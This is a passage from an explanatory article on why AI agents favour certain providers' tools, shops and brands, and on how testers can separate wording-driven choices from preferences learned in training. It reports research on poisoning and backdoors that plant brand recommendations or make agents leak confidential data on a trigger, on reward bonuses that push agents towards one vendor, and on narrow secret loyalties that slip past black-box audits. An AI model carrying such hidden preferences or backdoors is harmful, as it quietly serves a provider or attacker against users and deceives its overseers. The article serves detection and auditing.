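"Worse" has a narrow meaning in this experiment because the checking model saw only titles and extracts. It agreed with human judges on 85% to 89% of individual requirements, so some of the "worse" items were probably just as good, but random errors of this kind can't explain a gap between 68% and 2%. A site could still be better in ways the requirements didn't cover, such as more reliable delivery, which would be a good reason to choose its items. Separate tests in which the researchers relabelled the same items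 suggest that the site's name explains at least part of the preference. Nobody has yet repeated the measurement with tools, so the 68% may not apply to them.

### Popularity, documentation and quality

A model may favour a provider without any improper influence. The simplest explanation is that popular services appear in more public code and web pages, so models learn more about them during training. This preference often benefits users, who can find help more easily for a popular service.

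Zhang and colleagues compared the models' choices with cloud providers' market shares. Amazon had 32% of the market and appeared in just over 30% of the generated programs for cloud hosting, as popularity would predict. Microsoft's Azure had 23% of the market but appeared in only 2% of the programs. They conclude that factors other than popularity also matter. The comparison is rough because a company's market share is a poor guide to how much public code uses its services. The prompts also asked for "open-source services", a term that doesn't fit commercial clouds well.

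VIBench handles popularity better because it subtracts the controls' share, which also rises when a service is popular in everyone's training data. Catal and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't remove every effect of market dominance or documentation, and they say their results are not evidence of intent.

Good documentation can be a sound reason to choose a service, because a model is more likely to write working code for one it knows well. Familiarity could also explain why a model favours its maker. Google, for instance, may have had more examples of its own services to train on. That would still be a learned provider preference even if nobody intended it, and competitors would lose just as much business. The control models can't rule this out, since their makers would not have had the same examples.

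Quality also accounts for some of the preferences. In the web searches, sites whose items met users' requirements more often tended to have higher preference scores. Song and colleagues also noticed that agents used a site's reputation to fill in missing information. When a request set a price limit and the result showed no price, an agent might choose a preferred shop on the grounds that it was usually cheap. When the researchers gave both products the same acceptable price, the preferred shop's selection rate fell in all five models they tested, by between 3 and 28 points.

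People also shop on reputation, and it often serves them well. For some models, however, the preference fell only slightly when both shops had the same price. Qwen3.5-27B chose the preferred shop 96.4% of the time when no prices were shown and more than 93% of the time when the prices were equal.

Blankenstein and colleagues matched the tools in their *BiasBusters* experiments only by what they could do, so the services that models favoured might also have been the better ones. If a model favoured a service because it was better, it must have learned about the service in training or relied on the provider's own claims.

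## How can training give a model a preference for one provider?

Training can give a model a preference for one provider by exposing it to a lot of text about that provider, or by rewarding good choices that happen to involve that provider more often than its rivals. Someone can also plant a preference on purpose. Rewarding an agent for using one provider's product would probably work too, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

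### Repeated exposure

Blankenstein and colleagues tested the effect of exposure by training Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text about a single tool, which identifies the language of a text and is provided by API-Ninjas. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the training text as blog notes, how-to guides, release notes and similar documents of about 1,200 words each. The documents repeatedly gave the tool's name and description, and about half also covered its parameters. The training only taught Qwen3-8B to predict the next token of this text and did not reward it for choosing the tool.

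Before the extra training, the model chose the tool over four equivalent ones in 0.6% of trials. The rate was 12.2% after a third of the training, still 12.2% after two thirds, and 12.8% at the end. Exposure increased the rate twentyfold but left it below 20%, which would be an equal share among five tools.

Blankenstein and colleagues take the early plateau to mean that the effect of exposure saturates quickly, and conclude that exposure explains only part of the bias in tool selection. The plateau does show that more text of the same kind had almost no further effect in this run, since the final increase of 0.6 points is about three choices in 500. But the documents repeated the same few facts, which the model may have learned early on.

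Exposure could still raise a tool's share above the 13% plateau under other conditions. The experiment covered one model and one group of tools, with only three measurements after the start. It also used LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and this may limit how much the model's behavior can change. A popular provider appears in far more varied text, including working code, product comparisons and forum advice, and the effect of that exposure could level off at a very different share.

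The kind of text a name appears in also seems to matter. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, tested base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to answer questions. The base version of Tulu 3 8B completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. Pretraining had linked Firefox with recommendations and Chrome with being well known, so the provider mentioned most often is not necessarily the one a model recommends.

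### A shortcut learned from honest feedback

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on feedback about its answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for this, each training example is a request with two answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

For a single pair, DPO minimises this loss:

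L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

Here x is the request, and y₊ and y₋ are the better and worse answers. π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is that probability before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The formula doesn't represent why one answer is better, so any feature that the better answers tend to share can gain weight, including a provider's name.

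Song and colleagues tested this with three pairs of invented shopping sites, such as Kelto and Varnis, so that no model could have already learned a preference for any of them. They replaced the true sources of real products with these names. In each of 5,000 training pairs, one product met exactly one more of the user's requirements than the other, and that alone made it the right choice. The requests, product texts and right choices were the same in all three versions of the data, but Kelto carried the better product in 50% of pairs in one version, 80% in another and 20% in the third.

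They then tested three models, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters, on new requests. Each request came with two products that met the same requirements, and every product appeared under both site names and in both positions. After training on the 50% data, the models chose the target site (Kelto or its counterpart in the other pairs) 49% to 51% of the time. They chose it 70% to 75% of the time after the 80% data and 25% to 28% after the 20% data.

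Nobody has to intend this result. The labels were accurate, and in the 80% data the name Kelto was a sign of a better product. A model could improve its training score by giving the name some weight, especially when the requirements were hard to check. It then kept giving the name weight when the products were equally good.

The models did not rely on the name alone, however. Song and colleagues counted whichever choice the model assigned the higher probability, so a model that used only the name would have chosen Kelto every time. The name probably determined the choice when the model would otherwise have given the products similar probabilities.

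Training on a few thousand pairs was also enough to reverse a preference for a familiar company. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54% to 63% of pairs of equally good products. After training on pairs in which Amazon had the better product 80% of the time, they chose it in 78% to 83% of equal pairs. When Amazon had the better product in 20% of the training pairs, they chose it in 18% to 25%.

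Released models fit this explanation, since they tend to favour sites whose items meet more of the user's requirements. Across the 20 sites that each model saw most often in web searches, the correlation between the model's preference for a site and how well its items met the requirements was 0.78 for shopping, 0.60 for accommodation and 0.68 for research papers. But Song and colleagues do not know what the models' training data contained, and they say the correlation does not establish why the preferences arose.

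Their experiment also used products from shops rather than tool listings. Blankenstein and colleagues say it is an open question how preference training affects tool choice. They suggest that the training might implicitly reward certain writing styles, which would help any provider whose listing used them.

### Brand preferences without brands in the data

A model can learn Song and colleagues' shortcut only if the provider's name appears in the training pairs. But Parikh found that brand preferences shifted during DPO even when the data contained almost no brands.

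Parikh followed Tulu 3 8B and two OLMo models (3 7B and 3.1 32B), whose developers publish a version from every training stage. Parikh gave each version a short list to choose from, which included a market leader, such as Nike, and the brand that models tend to pick when asked for a recommendation, such as Brooks. Training on example answers changed the choice only slightly. DPO raised the recommended brand's share relative to the market leader by 24 points in OLMo 3 7B, 16 in OLMo 3.1 32B and 11 in Tulu, and later reinforcement learning kept it at roughly that level. Yet when Parikh searched 260,000 of OLMo 3's preference pairs for requests for advice in the study's 26 product categories, the preferred answer named the recommended brand only three times.

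The models must have learned something more general than a list of brands. When OLMo 3 7B had to choose a sauce, its probability of choosing pesto rose from 5% in the base model to 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. Parikh suspects the shift comes from the preferences of the models that judge which answers are better.

The evidence for that suspicion is weak. GPT-4o had rated the answers in Tulu's preference data, and DPO moved Tulu about 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends (90% interval 2 to 14). But Parikh had to identify those brands with a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. The two OLMo models showed no clear movement towards the brands that Qwen3 32B recommends, although Qwen3 32B wrote the better answer in half of their preference pairs. It is also unclear when OLMo 3 7B's preferences shifted. The probabilities it assigned to each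 brand changed at DPO, but its generated answers changed only during reinforcement learning.

If tool choice works the same way, preference data that never mentions a provider could still change how often the model calls that provider's tools, and searching the data for the provider's name would not reveal the cause.

### Planting a preference on purpose

Researchers have shown that training data can plant hidden behaviour in a model. AutoPoison automated the writing of poisoned examples in 2023. In 2024, Virtual Prompt Injection changed what models wrote about chosen topics without changing their other answers, and Sleeper Agents showed that deceptive behaviour could survive safety training. Researchers call such behaviour a backdoor when a particular cue in the input, known as a trigger, activates it. Something as ordinary as the name of a product category could trigger a planted preference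 for one provider.

*AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes planting brand recommendations of this kind in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the paper's example, any mention of fast food leads the model to recommend McDonald's, whatever the user wanted. With 200 poisoned examples, which made up a fifth of the fine-tuning data, the planted recommendation appeared in 94% to 96% of tests. With ten examples, or 1% of the data, it appeared in 31% to 61%.

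If the chosen brand was already popular, some of that success may have occurred without the poisoning. McDonald's, for instance, is the fast-food brand that models most often name or recommend in Parikh's tests. The large increase between ten and 200 examples still shows that the poisoned data had a strong effect.

A model's developer, who has full control over its training, could also plant a preference. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, using Llama 2, an old model. They found it much easier to make the model negative about a subject than positive. They scored the negativity of its answers from 0 to 1. For OpenAI, one of their three topics, the score started at 0.13. The most effective attack for making answers more negative raised it to 0.58, while the most effective one for making them more positive lowered it only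 to 0.10.

The model was already positive about all three topics, which left little room to make it more so. Tool selection leaves more room, because a provider that gets a fifth of the calls can still gain many more. But the result suggests that a provider might find it easier to make a model dislike its rivals than to make it like the provider itself. Either would bring the provider more calls when the model chooses among equivalent tools.

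A model's behaviour alone does not show whether its developer intended a preference. In Parikh's tests, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers when asked to recommend an AI assistant, while other companies' models named it in 15%. Deliberate promotion could explain this, but so could ordinary training that teaches a model what it is. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

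Other experiments have planted actions rather than recommendations. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) poisoned the records of tool use and web browsing that developers use to train agents. A small number of poisoned records made an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger appeared, while it still did its normal tasks well. Developers often train a cheaper model on records of a stronger model carrying out tasks. An attacker without access to the training data could therefore poison it by controlling a web page or tool that the stronger model used, and a tool provider already has this kind of control.

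*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) planted an action even earlier, during pretraining. The researchers trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned the models into agents using only clean data. With a trigger that could occur naturally in the agent's work, the largest model (4 billion parameters) carried out the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The figure was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The models almost never issued the command without the trigger, and their scores on ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor.

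The 92.7% figure would matter less to a provider seeking traffic than to an attacker who needs to succeed only once. If all the prompts were equally susceptible, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce that figure. A less natural trigger worked far less well, with a figure of 10.5% for the largest model.

The increase with model size may not hold for other attacks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, compared several methods under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. None of these experiments tested whether an agent could be made to quietly favour one provider's tool over equivalent ones, which is what a dishonest provider would want most.

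### Rewards for using one vendor's product

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks in a practice environment, such as a simulated office with email and files, and training makes its high-scoring attempts more likely. A vendor that supplied or sponsored such an environment could have the score include a bonus for using its own product. No published experiment appears to have trained an agent this way and then measured its choices among equivalent providers. The idea that the bonus would create a lasting preference is an inference, mainly from the shortcut that models learned about Kelto.

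Rewards that score the choice of tool already exist. *OpenReward* (2025) trains models to use tools when judging answers, with this reward:

R = R_answer + sign(R_answer) · λ · R_tool

R_answer rewards a correct judgement, R_tool is 1 for the correct choice of tool and 0 for an incorrect one, and λ sets the size of the bonus. The model gets the bonus only if its final judgement is also correct. Someone has to define the correct tool, and if only one of two equivalent tools counts as correct, the reward favors that tool's vendor. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) comes closer to rewarding the use of a particular product. Its reward can include how many times the agent called each tool, so the agent learns to respect preferences about which tools to use. Neither system was designed to promote a vendor.

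Even a small bonus can have a large effect. In GRPO, a widely used method, the agent attempts the same task several times, and training compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose that eight attempts all succeed, with a reward of 1.1 for the four that used vendor A and 1.0 for the four that used vendor B. The mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so A's attempts score +1 and B's score −1. These are the same values they would get if all of A's attempts had succeeded and all of B's had failed. (Some versions of GRPO skip the division, which makes the push towards A much weaker.)

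*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of this size, though without rival vendors. The model could use a tool to zoom in on part of an image, and it earned an extra 0.1 for a correct answer that used the tool. With this bonus, its tool use rose substantially, both on problems it could not solve alone and on those it could, so some of the calls were unnecessary.

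Rewards can also create tool habits without a bonus for using a tool. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), training that rewarded only correct answers increased the number of turns in which Qwen2.5-7B called a tool from 2.2 to 6.8. A vendor could benefit from a similar side effect if its product was the only one in the training environment, or the only one that worked reliably. The agent might then associate the product with success and keep choosing it after release, even if the alternatives worked equally well.

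It is unclear how consistent such a pattern would have to be. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents trained by reinforcement learning learned to choose tools based on superficial cues in the prompt. The effect grew as the cue became a more reliable guide to the task and largely disappeared when the correlation fell below about 80%. Song and colleagues saw a clear effect at 80% in preference training but did not test values between 50% and 80%. A vendor's name in a listing may also work differently from a cue in a prompt.

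Reinforcement learning might also preserve a model's existing preference, because the agent gets feedback only on the tools it tries. If an agent chose a tool in 0.6% of attempts, as Qwen3-8B did before the exposure experiment, the tool would appear in only about 5% of groups of eight attempts. Even if that tool worked better than the favourite, the agent would rarely discover this. And as long as the favourite completes the task, rewarding success does little to encourage a switch. In the experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, reinforcement learning that rewarded successful outcomes made agents better at their normal tasks but did not remove the planted behaviour.

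## How can a steered choice be told apart from a learned preference?

A tester can distinguish a steered choice from a learned preference by changing either the listing or the model and keeping everything else the same. Suppose an agent calls provider A's weather tool far more often than provider B's. If A's wording steered the choice, rewriting A's listing will change its share of calls, and B can get more calls by copying A's text. If the model has learned to prefer A, A will keep its advantage when both listings are equally good, but may lose it when a different model makes the choice.

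| | Steered selection | Learned provider preference |
|---|---|---|
| Who can cause it | Anyone who can edit the listing, usually the provider | Anyone who shapes the training data or rewards, often without meaning to |
| How far it spreads | To every agent that reads the listing, though some models respond more than others | To every application that runs the model, wherever the model recognises the provider |
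| How long it lasts | Until someone rewrites the listing or rivals copy the wording | Until someone retrains or replaces the model |
| Where the evidence lies | In the listing and its earlier versions | In the training records, the weights and comparisons between models |

Steered selection is easier to investigate than a learned preference, because anyone who can connect to a server can read its tool listings. Few people outside a model's developer can see what the model trained on, so for most models, outsiders have to infer a learned preference from behaviour.

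### A test in six steps

The experiments on tools, shopping and news suggest the following procedure for a group of equivalent tools:

1. Rotate or shuffle the list so that every tool appears equally often in every place.
2. Give all the tools the same description, tool name and parameter schema, so that only the providers' names differ.
3. Restore the original descriptions, then swap them between providers.
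4. Hide the providers' names, then put them back on the wrong tools.
5. Replace the real names with invented ones.
6. Repeat the trials with other models and, where possible, with earlier versions of the same model.

The first check is for the effect of option order, because a strong position bias can hide everything else. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models on choices between real New York hotels. Five picked whichever hotel was listed first 88% to 100% of the time. Kireyev excluded them from further analysis because their choices revealed nothing about how they weighed price, quality or brand.

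The second step has to cover the whole listing. If A's email tool calls its recipient field `to` and B's calls it `recipient_id`, the agent will probably choose A's tool most of the time even if the descriptions are identical, and a careless tester could mistake this for a preference for A itself.

Hiding a provider's name can be difficult because it may appear in the server name, the description and any web address. Different forms of a name can also have different effects. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models preferred one source of information over others. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it saw the full name, but only 53% when it saw the service's X handle. A test that used only an abbreviated server name could therefore miss a preference that the full name would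 trigger.

Invented names need checking too, since one may belong to a real company. In *Incumbent Advantage*, a study of skincare recommendations, Chu and Hou (2026) generated brand names, searched the web for existing uses, and then screened out names that the models recognised.

Asking a model which provider it prefers is a poor substitute for these trials. Khan and colleagues found that models' stated preferences often differed from the choices they made between pieces of content with the same meaning but different sources attached. GPT-4.1-Mini, for example, seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher follower counts when it chose between stories.

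### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Providers A and B offer equivalent weather tools. One description praises its tool and the other is plain, and the tester lists each tool first in half the trials. The agent calls A in 85% of trials when A has the description with praise, and in 35% when B has it.

Let p be the provider's effect on A's share and d the effect of having the better description, both in percentage points. Without either effect, A would get 50%. If the effects simply add, then:

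50 + p + d = 85

50 + p − d = 35

Adding the two equations gives p = 10, and subtracting them gives d = 25, so the provider is worth 10 points and the description 25. With 500 independent trials in each arrangement, both estimates would have a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the provider's 10 points would be a real effect.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that the effects add. A third arrangement, with the same description on both tools, can test it. If the effects add, A should get 60% of the selections. A conditional logit model, which adds the effects on a different scale, predicts 64%, so a result near either figure would support roughly the same conclusion.

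But suppose A gets 80% when the descriptions are equal. The provider alone then adds 30 points to A's share, praise for A adds only five more, and praise for B lowers A's share by 45. The two swapped arrangements would give the same results as before, so a tester who ran only those would badly underestimate the preference for A.

The 10 points also can't yet be called a learned preference, because they could come from anything that stayed with A when the descriptions moved, such as its name or its parameter schema. Suppose A's tool is chosen 60% of the time when the descriptions are equal, and the tester then swaps only the providers' names. If that same tool, now under the other name, falls to 40%, the advantage moved with the name. If it stays at 60%, something else in the listing is responsible.

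### Scrambling and swapping real listings

Blankenstein and colleagues tried several of these steps on the real listings in their ten groups of equivalent tools. They replaced parts of the listings with random text, exchanged names within each group, and swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools. They measured how far the pattern of calls moved using the formula for δ, but compared the new shares with the original ones instead of an even split.

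Scrambling all the tool and parameter descriptions shifted Gemini's choices by 0.45, meaning 45% of the calls would have to move to restore the original pattern. Scrambling only the favourite tool's description produced a shift of 0.42, and swapping that description with the least popular tool's produced 0.34. Scrambling everything, including the tool names, had the largest effect, while changing names alone had smaller and less predictable effects. GPT-3.5 also responded more to descriptions than to names, though it was less sensitive overall.

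These results fit steered selection better than a learned preference for particular names. If the models had strong preferences of that kind, their calls should have followed the names when the researchers swapped them, but they did not do so consistently. The test provides little evidence about famous companies, though, because many services on the marketplace are probably too obscure for a model to have learned much about them.

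Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools had very different effects from one group to another. In one group, the two tools also switched popularity, as expected if descriptions steer the choice. In another, the least popular tool gained only a few calls, while tools that nobody had edited gained or lost calls. In a third, the swap changed almost nothing, so the favourite's advantage must have come from its name, its parameters or something the model had learned about it.

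Swapping is a cleaner test than scrambling. A tool with a description made of random characters looks broken, so avoiding it is sensible regardless of any preference the model has about the provider. Scrambling the descriptions and parameter descriptions of the whole group doesn't produce a neutral choice either. It made Gemini's calls more concentrated, with δ at about 0.42 to 0.43, compared with 0.365 for tools in the main experiment.

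The skew that remains after scrambling is not clear evidence of a learned provider preference. Blankenstein and colleagues suggest that it reflects hidden tendencies in the models, which is possible, but even their most thorough scramble left the parameter names intact. Differences such as `to` versus `recipient_id` could therefore still have influenced the models' choices.

### Why two studies disagree about parameters

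Blankenstein and colleagues randomised the text that explains each parameter but kept the parameter's name, type and place in the schema. This had the smallest effect of any change in their experiments. Li and colleagues later found that parameter schemas mattered most, but they changed the names and the structure.

A field called `location` hardly needs an explanation, so replacing its explanation with gibberish has little effect on a model. An explanation matters more when the field's name is misleading, which is why adding one helped the email tool with `recipient_id`. Even then, an explanation doesn't always help. When Li and colleagues explained the fields inside a grouped input for placing orders, some models selected the tool more often and others less often.

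The studies also used different models and changed the descriptions in different ways. One replaced them with nonsense, while the other compared a short, accurate description with a fuller one. Destroying a description naturally has a larger effect than leaving out some details, so descriptions look more important in the study that used nonsense. The findings are therefore compatible, and scrambling the parameter names in the *BiasBusters* listings would be a way to check this.

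### Hiding and exchanging names

The best evidence that a name alone can sway a model comes from web search. Song and colleagues tested how much agents' preferences for certain websites depended on recognising the site. They showed the agents the same search results in three versions. One hid the web addresses and masked the sites' names in the text, one restored only the addresses, and one restored both.

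Restoring all the hidden information raised the average preference score of favoured sites by 5.8 percentage points and lowered that of avoided sites by 5.9. In nine of eleven models, restoring the addresses was enough to produce more than 80% of this widening. Hiding the names weakened the preferences but did not eliminate them. The remaining preferences may come from differences between the items that the requirements did not capture, or from models recognising a shop by how it writes its product pages.

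Relabelling avoids most of these problems because the items stay the same. Song and colleagues took pairs of items that met the same requirements, one from a site the model preferred and one from a site it avoided. They tested each pair in both orders, with the correct site labels and with the labels swapped, so any advantage from an item's text or position cancelled out.

All 12 models chose shopping items, accommodation and research papers more often when they carried the preferred site's name, though not all of the accommodation results were statistically clear. The effect was largest in shopping, where the gap between the two site names' shares of chosen products ranged from 19 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano to 65 for Llama-4-Maverick. About 82% of the products Llama-4-Maverick chose had the preferred site's name on them. For accommodation, the gaps ranged from 2.5 to 24 points.

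News stories show the same pattern. Khan and colleagues had models choose one of three articles about each of 3,855 events. The articles came from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and the researchers hid, showed or swapped the outlets' names. Swapping the names noticeably shifted the choices. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they still chose right-leaning articles when these carried the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets.

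Neither study used tool listings. The closest experiments with tools are in *BiasBusters*, which swapped tool names, and in a test by Faghih and colleagues, where mentioning OpenAI or Google increased calls to a tool. Relabelling could settle some open cases, such as the strong preference Wang observed for Tomorrow.io over the US National Weather Service.

Statistical adjustment is a weaker substitute when a tester can't relabel anything. Kireyev estimated models' preferences for hotel chains by adjusting for price, star rating, reviews and several other features. Of the 23 models that didn't just choose by position, 11 preferred all five chains to comparable independent hotels. After a further adjustment for neighbourhood, only seven did. GPT-5.4's odds of choosing Wyndham also fell, from about 8.8 times those of an independent hotel to about 3.4 times. Some of the apparent brand preference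 was a preference for certain locations, and unrecorded features could account for more of it.

### What invented names can show

Replacing real company names with invented ones can separate the effect of a model's prior knowledge of a provider from the effect of its listing's wording. If company A keeps its advantage when both companies have invented names, the cause must be something else in the listing. If the advantage disappears, the real names probably mattered.

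Comparing a real brand name with invented ones is a slightly different test. Chu and Hou offered three models a choice of ten skincare products with the same price, rating, reviews and ingredients. One had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and nine had invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, whereas random choice would have picked it in 10% of them.

This could mean that the models favor known brands or penalize unknown ones. Chu and Hou argue from further tests that a general penalty for unfamiliar names doesn't explain the result. The distinction hardly matters to a new provider, which loses the sale either way. But a tester who wants to know whether a model prefers one established company to another should compare their real names on identical listings, as well as each name with an invented one.

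### Replacing the model

The other half of the test is to change the model while keeping the listings fixed. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had AI agents shop in a simulated store. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash from a preview to its official release, sales shifted substantially between products, and the model's position bias reversed from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top.

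A model can change without the tester noticing. Blankenstein and colleagues saw unusually large variation in DeepSeek's choices between runs with the same settings. They traced it to a silent update of the model behind the service, and the anomaly disappeared when they repeated all the runs on one version. Anyone comparing listings over several weeks therefore needs to record the exact model version, because a change in the model could look like an effect of the wording.

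Models differ in how they read tool listings, so a new model choosing a different tool does not prove that the old one preferred a provider. Anand and Chattaraj (2026) measured this difference in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*. A canary tool is a decoy based on a real tool, with one property changed to make it the wrong choice. The decoy a model calls shows what it failed to check. For example, one kind of decoy has outdated data, and another requires an access key that the agent doesn't have.

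The researchers gave eight models the same decoys across 120 tasks. The average share of calls that went to decoys ranged from 1% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 38% for Llama 3.1 8B. The decoy that worked best on the six larger commercial models had a description that exaggerated what it could do. In one run, GPT-4.1 used a "research-grade" converter to turn five miles into kilometres, although an ordinary converter was available.

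These decoys show that replacing the model can drastically change the effect of the same text. They don't measure provider preference, since no provider's reputation is involved. To identify a learned provider preference, a tester has to equalise the listings before comparing models.

The comparison can also fail in the opposite direction, because replacing one model with another will change nothing if both learned the same preference. Khan and colleagues found that models with strong preferences tended to rank sources alike, possibly because they had trained on much of the same web text. The control group that Catal and colleagues used in VIBench has the same limitation.

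Khan and colleagues found more specific evidence by comparing two models built on the same base, Llama 3.1 8B. Meta trained one to follow instructions, and DeepSeek trained the other on reasoning written by its R1 model. The two models' source preferences differed markedly, so the training after the base model must have shaped them. Sharing a maker doesn't guarantee similar preferences. In Kireyev's hotel tests, two models from one company agreed on hotel brands no more than two models from different companies did.

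Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, applied a more complete version of this test to cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. They trained each of two pretrained models separately on its own original instruction data and on the other's, which produced four combinations. If models with the same pretraining have similar biases regardless of the instruction data, the biases probably come from pretraining, but if the biases vary with the instruction data, they probably come from the later training. The same exchange could show where a preference for a tool provider comes from, but it requires a base model and training data that many companies don't release.

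### Cases that fall between the two

Praise in a tool's description steers selection only because training made models respond to it. Steered selection therefore depends on training as well as on the text.

A model can learn to favor descriptions that praise a tool, or to favor a particular company. Both tendencies depend on training, but swapping the descriptions of competing tools distinguishes them. Favoring praise benefits any provider that writes it, and a rival can copy the wording within minutes. If the model favors a company, a rival loses even with an identical listing.

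The swap test could still miss one form of favouritism. Suppose a developer trained a model to favour an unusual phrase that only one provider used. The advantage would move with the phrase, so the test would classify it as steered selection, even though the developer had meant it to benefit that provider. Rivals could copy the phrase once they noticed it, but until then it would have the same effect as a planted preference.

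A line such as "Developed by Google" can combine steering with a learned preference. Deleting it changes which tool the model chooses, but its effect may depend on what the model has learned about Google. A tester could add the line to each tool's description in turn, then repeat the trials with an invented company's name. If only the Google version attracts extra calls, the model is responding to the company's reputation. If the invented name works equally well, the model may favor any listing that names a developer.

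Whether a choice was steered affects who is responsible for it. A provider has done nothing wrong if its tool is labeled truthfully and the model picks it because of a preference it already had, but an attacker can use a false label to exploit the same preference and get calls for someone else's tool. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could do this by imitating a trusted brand, because models tend to treat similar-looking versions of a name alike.

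### When the effects don't add

Real effects often depend on each other, unlike those in the invented example, which gave one number for the description and one for the provider. In the skincare experiment, the real brand won every time when the products were otherwise identical. When Chu and Hou gave an invented brand slightly better ratings in a direct comparison, it won 64% of the time even with the smallest advantage they tested. Across all their trials, brand explained only 1.2% of the variation in rankings, compared with 82.4% for price, ratings and other product details.

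Both results are right because the brand acted mainly as a tiebreaker, with a huge effect when the products were otherwise identical and a small one when they differed. Testing only identical products would therefore exaggerate the brand's importance in an ordinary shop, while testing only unequal products might miss its effect. The effect also varied by model. With the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of trials with GPT-4o-mini but only 22% with Claude Sonnet.

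A claim in a description also helped an invented brand much more when its competitors didn't make the same claim. The real brand's share fell from 100% to about 20% when one invented brand cited a made-up clinical study, but was about 94% when all nine invented brands did so.

Similar interactions occur with tools. When Anand and Chattaraj used only the decoys chosen for each task, GPT-4.1 chose the decoy with exaggerated powers in 58% of the tasks that included it. When they added all six kinds of decoy to every task, the rate was 29%. Blankenstein and colleagues tested pairs of tools from a group of five equivalent ones and found that the amount of bias depended heavily on which two they used.

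A statement such as "the provider is worth 10 points" holds only for a particular model, set of tools and kind of request. Testing every combination of two descriptions and two names would show whether the effect of a description depends on the name it is paired with. With five tools and four parts of a listing to vary, there are too many combinations to test, so a tester has to concentrate on the ones users are likely to meet.

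### Preferences that a test may never trigger

Ordinary preferences can depend on the request. Khan and colleagues found that models selected the retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics but only 51% of the time for groceries. The difference is reasonable, since Best Buy specialises in electronics, but a test with only grocery requests would have missed the preference.

A planted preference could have a much narrower trigger, such as a certain country, job title or type of customer. If one request in a thousand contains the trigger, a random sample of 500 requests has about a 61% chance of containing none. Even if one appears, a single choice doesn't establish a pattern. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) report that black-box audits, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs, have missed narrow planted loyalties.

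A clean result therefore means the tester found no preference under the conditions tested. Requests from the application's real users make a better sample than invented ones, and a tester can include cases where a provider would gain most from favouritism, such as large orders. Neither precaution can cover every trigger.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal intent

If a model clearly prefers A after the whole procedure, its developer may have rewarded it for choosing A. But A may also appear more often in public code, or A's tools may have worked better in honest training examples. All these histories can produce the same selection rates. Kireyev similarly argues that behaviour alone can't show whether a model has a preference for a hotel brand or has absorbed associations with it from its training text. A developer that planted a preference could also make it small enough to resemble an ordinary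 one.

Training records could narrow the possibilities. Saved versions of the model would show at which stage the preference appeared. If it emerged during reinforcement learning, investigators could check whether the reward included a bonus for A's product and who supplied the practice environment. If it emerged during preference training, they could count how often the answer marked as better involved A, and check whether those answers really were better. The developer could also retrain the model without the suspect examples. If the preference disappeared, those examples would be a likely cause.

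Records can also help to find deliberate tampering. Lamerton and Roger found that a language model could pick out planted examples by reading samples of the training data, even when such examples made up only a small fraction of it, though it became less precise as the fraction shrank. Showing intent requires more evidence. A bonus for one vendor's product in the reward code would be hard to explain innocently unless the developer had documented a reason. But a dataset in which A usually has the better answer could simply mean that A's tools were better, and investigators would need messages, contracts or instructions to the people who built the dataset to show that the bias was deliberate.

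Parikh's results for OLMo 3 suggested that searching the data for a provider's name may not be enough. Counting how often the name appears near words of approval may not help either. Khan and colleagues counted how often news outlets' names appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text, but the counts did not explain the models' rankings. Fox News had high counts but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked high. Even with complete records, then, an investigator might rule out an obvious bonus or planted advertisements without finding where the preference came from.

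## Which defences work, and against which kind of bias?

Most tested defences change the tool listing, so they can reduce steered selection but do little about preferences the model has learned. Retraining can reduce a learned preference, but only someone who can train the model can do it. One tested method acts on both kinds of bias by having a model decide which tools are adequate and then picking among them at random, though this has drawbacks.

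Shuffling the list is still a sensible first step, although it evens out only position bias.

### Rewriting what the provider wrote

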